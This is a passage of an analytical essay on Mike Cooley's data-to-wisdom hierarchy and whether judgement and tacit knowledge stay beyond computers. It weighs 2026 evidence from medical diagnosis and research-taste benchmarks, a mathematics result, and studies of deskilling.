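Control engineers also discussed Cooley's ideas. O'Neill, Stapleton and colleagues based *A Discourse on AI and Society*, their paper for a 2020 world congress on automatic control, on his poem "Insulting Machines". In the poem, Cooley asks whether a greater calculus will "pass the Sullenberger Hudson river test". Chesley Sullenberger, an airline pilot, landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds had disabled both his engines. O'Neill and colleagues warn that automation leaves people to accept a machine's calculation "without judgment". They share Cooley's conclusion and argue for it from the poem and his last book, *Delinquent Genius* (2018). Cooley had worked with members of the federation behind the congress for nearly forty years, at first in its committee on the social impact of automation. The writers also belonged to the journal's circle. The other two were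 Karamjit Gill and Dietrich Brandt, whom Cooley had introduced to the journal, and Stapleton sat on its editorial board.

Van Meter (2020), a lawyer with no apparent connection to this group, did mention Cooley's version. *Revising the DIKW Pyramid* lists him with Zeleny, Ackoff and Cleveland among the academics who addressed the model, a list taken from an earlier history. Van Meter objects that the pyramid treats more data as a source of more wisdom, although much data is false. For example, American schools had heavily overreported shootings in a federal survey. She proposes overlapping circles instead. Cooley could have supported her argument, since he never promised that data would become information, but she mentions him only as part of the model's history.

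Some recent work on human-centred AI uses the term quite differently. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2026) defines AI as any arrangement that outsources some part of human cognitive labour, however small, to machines or algorithms. On this definition all AI is human-centred, because it depends on people whose work is often hidden. Cooley would have agreed about the hidden work, having seen programmers try to build a turner's intelligence into a machine tool. But he used "human-centred" for a goal that most systems failed to meet, and a definition that covers every system can't be used to tell good systems from bad ones. Whether the paper cites him is unconfirmed.

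Judging by the known citations, the hierarchy seems to have had little influence outside *AI & Society*. Satinder Gill quotes it and builds on it, Karamjit Gill uses the sequence without crediting it, and both are editors of the journal, which Cooley chaired. His idea of human-centred systems had wider influence. Karamjit Gill credits the wider movement with providing a basis for a European Union programme on "anthropocentric" technology in the 1990s, which led to joint projects with Japan. Cooley's work has been translated into more than twenty languages, so the hierarchy may also have readers who have not cited it in English-language journals.

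## Does judgement stay out of a computer's reach?

Cooley never set out in full why the upper levels should belong to people, but his writing on skill suggests an argument:

1. Judgement and wisdom rest on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words.
2. Computers handle only what somebody has made explicit.
3. So computers cannot reach the levels that need judgement and wisdom.

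Cooley's conclusion follows only if judgement is impossible without tacit knowledge. If people merely happen to use tacit knowledge when they judge, a computer might reach equally good decisions in another way, much as chess programs beat grandmasters by searching far more positions than a person could.

### Learning what nobody wrote down

The claim that computers handle only explicit knowledge was roughly true of the expert systems Cooley knew, which applied only rules that somebody had been able to state. In *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, Yuan (2026) similarly argues that current AI is strongest with explicit knowledge, while human experts sense trouble before any formal indicator shows it. Yuan offers no experiment, and also proposes recording experts' signals over long periods so that a computer could partly model them. If that could work, the limit applies to today's systems rather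 than to computers in general.

A program that learns from examples does not need the expert's rule. Suppose the machinist's firm records the vibration during several thousand cuts and labels each recording by whether the surface came out spoiled. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random, so its first guesses are poor. After each batch of guesses, the training program compares them with the labels and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The guesses gradually improve, and the engineers then test the network on recordings they held back from training. If it does well on these too, it has picked up a regularity that the machinist never stated and that the engineers may be unable to find in the weights.

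Cooley could answer that the computer is still calculating, since it only multiplies and adds as instructed. That is true, but none of the instructions is about vibration. The argument uses "explicit" in two senses. The computer's steps are explicit, but what it has learned about cutting metal is not, at least in any form a person could read as a rule.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the line of programs from AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, to AlphaProof, which proves theorems. A trained network proposes moves or proof steps, and an exact checker accepts or rejects the outcome. The checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but the network's weights steer the search towards promising steps, and nobody can put into words how they do so.

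A network can learn only from what somebody has recorded, so a weaker version of the claim still holds. If the machinist also relies on the smell of hot coolant but the firm recorded only vibration, the network cannot learn that part of her skill.

Cooley's ally Howard Rosenbrock divided work between computers and people by ability. Cooley reports that Rosenbrock thought the computer excelled at analysis and numerical computation, and the human mind at pattern recognition, assessing complicated situations and "the intuitive leap to new solutions". That was a fair description of the computers he worked with, but computers now recognise patterns very well. Polanyi's opening example of tacit knowledge was picking out a familiar face without being able to say how, and cheap cameras can now recognise faces.

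The intuitive leap is no longer clearly beyond a computer's reach either. In July 2026 somebody using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Chuma and colleagues recount that a brief calculation can verify it, but that the mathematician Terence Tao thought it looked like a "massive miracle" when presented that way. Whatever happened inside the model, the result was a counterexample that mathematicians had not found.

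### Which tacit knowledge can training capture?

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but don't, because they guard it, take it for granted or have never met anyone who needed to be told. The bank clerk who remembered when the university paid its staff had this kind of knowledge. It is probably the easiest of the three for training to capture, because people leave traces of what they take for granted throughout their records.

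Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle or a turner's feel for a cut, depends on the body. The record-playback machines only repeated a person's movements, so they could not adjust to an unusually hard piece of metal. A controller with suitable sensors could adjust if it had been trained on hard pieces. Much of the skill that Cooley admired in the workshop is somatic, and nothing about it seems to permanently prevent machines from acquiring it.

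Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. Cycling through a city takes balance and a sense of what local drivers expect and tolerate. A language model can learn much of this from what people have written, but its knowledge goes out of date when people's habits change. Chuma and colleagues designed a type of computer memory, and some of them work for a company that sells it. They match relational and somatic knowledge to features of that memory but admit that nothing in it corresponds to collective knowledge.

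Cooley's argument is strongest for collective knowledge, such as an architect's sense of what a town will accept, and much of what Satinder Gill means by tacit knowledge that arises between people. But this shows only that a computer must keep learning from a community, as an architect who moves to a new town must.

### A test of diagnosis

In the study behind Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they were ready to name a disease. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and doctors with reference materials 36%. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives 22% for doctors without references. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

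字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes one of the cases, a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. Used on its own, OpenAI's GPT-5 investigated nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, suggested scurvy and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. The system has one model play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the work. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), much of the system's accuracy came from improvements in the underlying models, which the division into roles amplified.

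Choosing the next test when several diseases fit the symptoms is judgement by any ordinary standard, and no stated rule determined the choice. But the comparison favours the system, because Microsoft did not include the specialists to whom hospitals would normally send cases this hard. EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the simulation also did not establish whether patients would have done better. A hospital study with real patients is meant to follow.

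The cases were also written records, so somebody had already noticed the bleeding gums and asked about fruit. The system had to ask for such facts, but it did not have to notice them in a frightened patient who was talking about something else. Nor did it have to decide whether a frail person should go through with a treatment, a question the journal does not answer.

### A test of choosing experiments

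*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested deciding what to try next, a skill closer to those of Cooley's design office. The model under test, called the Researcher, could only describe experiments. A second AI model, the Coder, wrote the programs, ran them and reported back. The eight tasks came from AI research and included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same Coder under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard.

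They scored each model by how efficiently it used the computing time. If the best expert needs 20 hours to reach a result and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably beat the experts, but by how much is very uncertain.

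The test does not include choosing the problem. It also provides a quick, reliable measure of progress, which researchers often have to devise themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from a score of 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts used for comparison had been allowed to see their scores.

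Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Cooley would have expected the researchers' habit to come from long practice, although it is also easy to state as a rule.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality. They had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the result is weak support for Cooley's description of machines as "totally non-creative". Most people and most of the better models combined known methods.

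Anthropic came closer to testing the choice of problem. It asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given their preferences. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time, so people were still clearly ahead of that model. But the test measured agreement with experts, and nobody ran the proposed studies to see whether the experts were right.

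### Three replies for Cooley

Cooley could rely on the words "by people" and say that knowledge is by definition something people have. That would protect his conclusion, but only by making it a claim about vocabulary. The definition would not deter a firm that wants to replace its toolmakers with a machine, because the firm does not care whether what the machine has is called knowledge.

A better reply is that succeeding at a task is not the same as understanding it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by 25 Fields Medallists, including himself. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Chuma and colleagues report that Tao has also complained that some people now announce AI results they cannot answer questions about, and that fewer seminars and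 collaborations follow these results than follow human solutions.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind objected in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding changes. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians already accept although its proof is too long for any one of them to absorb fully. This shows that a community can divide the work of understanding, but not that it can do without understanding. The declaration warns that people will stop understanding and does not claim that machines can't understand, so it supports Cooley's case for keeping people involved more than his case about what computers can do.

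*Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (Willems, Hotan and colleagues, 2025) cites the view that a program may diagnose skin cancer but the diagnosis means nothing to it. A doctor also has to work out what the diagnosis means for the patient, which the Microsoft study did not measure. But a patient with scurvy needs vitamin C whether or not the diagnosis means anything to the computer. Cooley can't easily dismiss a program's results, because his own hierarchy ends in action.

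The last reply is that people choose the ends and are responsible for them. Participants at a Stanford symposium in spring 2026 roughly agreed that deciding which questions matter remained human, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026). That was before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn. *rTaste* (2026), a study of research agents, cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This describes what the labs do, and they may have reasons for it other than the agents' ability.

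Answering for a decision is different, because it does not depend on ability. A court can hold a doctor liable and a hospital can dismiss her, but neither penalty would have much point for a program. This is the best of the three replies, because it gives people a role that better software would not take away. However, it is a reason to assign judgement to people, and it leaves open whether a machine could judge as well as they do.

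### Artificial wisdom

The computer scientists Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2023) argue in *From Knowledge to Wisdom* that machines can reach even the top level, wisdom. They define it as the correct application of knowledge through effective behaviour that creates "pragmatic and ethical values". They count an agent as wise in its domain if it meets a suitable specification, covering both its task and its ethical limits, in every situation it may encounter. The method it uses does not matter. They are responding to Ackoff, who thought that nobody could ever automate wisdom.

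Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say that an automatic door is wise by this definition, since it opens when somebody approaches and does not close on anyone. But the door's designers decided that people should get through unharmed, and if an overly simple specification makes the door behave foolishly, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call that a design flaw. The definition therefore leaves the choice of ends to whoever writes the specification, and Ackoff used "wisdom" to mean that choice. It also drops Cooley's requirement of practice, since the door meets the definition from its first day of use.

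Wiedermann and van Leeuwen are more cautious about language models, which they say have an "illusory wisdom". They advise users to test whether an answer is well founded by asking for explanations and opposing arguments. This is sensible, but the user then needs enough judgement to assess the explanation. They also note that no general procedure can determine whether an agent is wise, so designers would have to guarantee its wisdom in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Pathway to Our Future* (2024), they conceded that general wisdom-generating systems did not yet exist. Their case that a machine could be wise depends on how they define wisdom, much as Cooley's case against machine knowledge depends on how he defined knowledge.

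### Should people keep judging anyway?

Cooley often conflated the claim that machines cannot judge with the claim that people should go on judging. The 2026 tests are strong evidence against the first claim in its general form. They do not weaken the second, and may make it more urgent, because people are tempted to hand decisions only to machines that make them well.

The main evidence for the second claim is loss of skill. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors looked for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. After a few months of routine AI assistance, experienced doctors found fewer adenomas when they worked without it. This is much better evidence than Cooley's story about the HARNESS architects because it measures the doctors' work directly.

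Still, a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload. It also covers only examinations done without AI. If doctors find more adenomas with the software than they ever did alone, patients could be better off overall even if the doctors' skill has declined. The decline would matter when the software fails, or when somebody has to notice that it is wrong.

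Skill can also fail to develop. Chuma and colleagues cite Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that programmers had a weaker grasp of an unfamiliar code library if AI had helped them learn it. In Cooley's terms, they had less practice in applying information, so less of it became knowledge. The Fields medallists have the same worry about students, whose years of training used to produce both answers and the ability to ask new questions. These arguments hold even if machines are good at judging, but they depend on people still needing the skill, which has to be argued job by job.

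### Dividing the work

Practice also shows a tension in Cooley's thinking. He refused to split design into a creative part for the designer and a routine part for the computer, yet his hierarchy suggests a similar split, with data and information for the machine and knowledge and wisdom for people. The Greater London Enterprise Board's medical program came close to this split, as the computer held the core of established facts while doctor and patient dealt with the rest.

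Cooley could reply that the levels describe how a person learns, not how work should be divided between people and computers. The machinist became wise by working with the readings herself. But if so, telling people that the upper levels belong to them gives them little protection, because a computer that takes over only the lower levels can still take away the practice people need to reach the upper ones.

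Willems and colleagues share Cooley's dislike of splitting jobs. They criticise studies that treat an occupation as a bundle of separate tasks, each of which AI can take over without disturbing the others. In one example, the Dutch police introduced a program to predict crime and then had to create a new job for people who could interpret its predictions for managers. Policing still required judgement, but some of it had passed to these interpreters, who gained influence over how officers worked.

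TasteVal happens to test such a split, because the Researcher planned the experiments and the Coder carried them out. Jaffe and Sherburn also had one model, Opus 4.8, do both jobs. It scored 0.80 alone and 0.84 with the work divided, a difference well within the margin of error, and working alone cost about half as much. So separating hand from brain did no measurable harm to the results. But Cooley objected mostly to its effect on the worker. A designer who spends years reading other people's reports may well forget how to design, whereas Opus 4.8 is no worse at programming after a week of only planning experiments.
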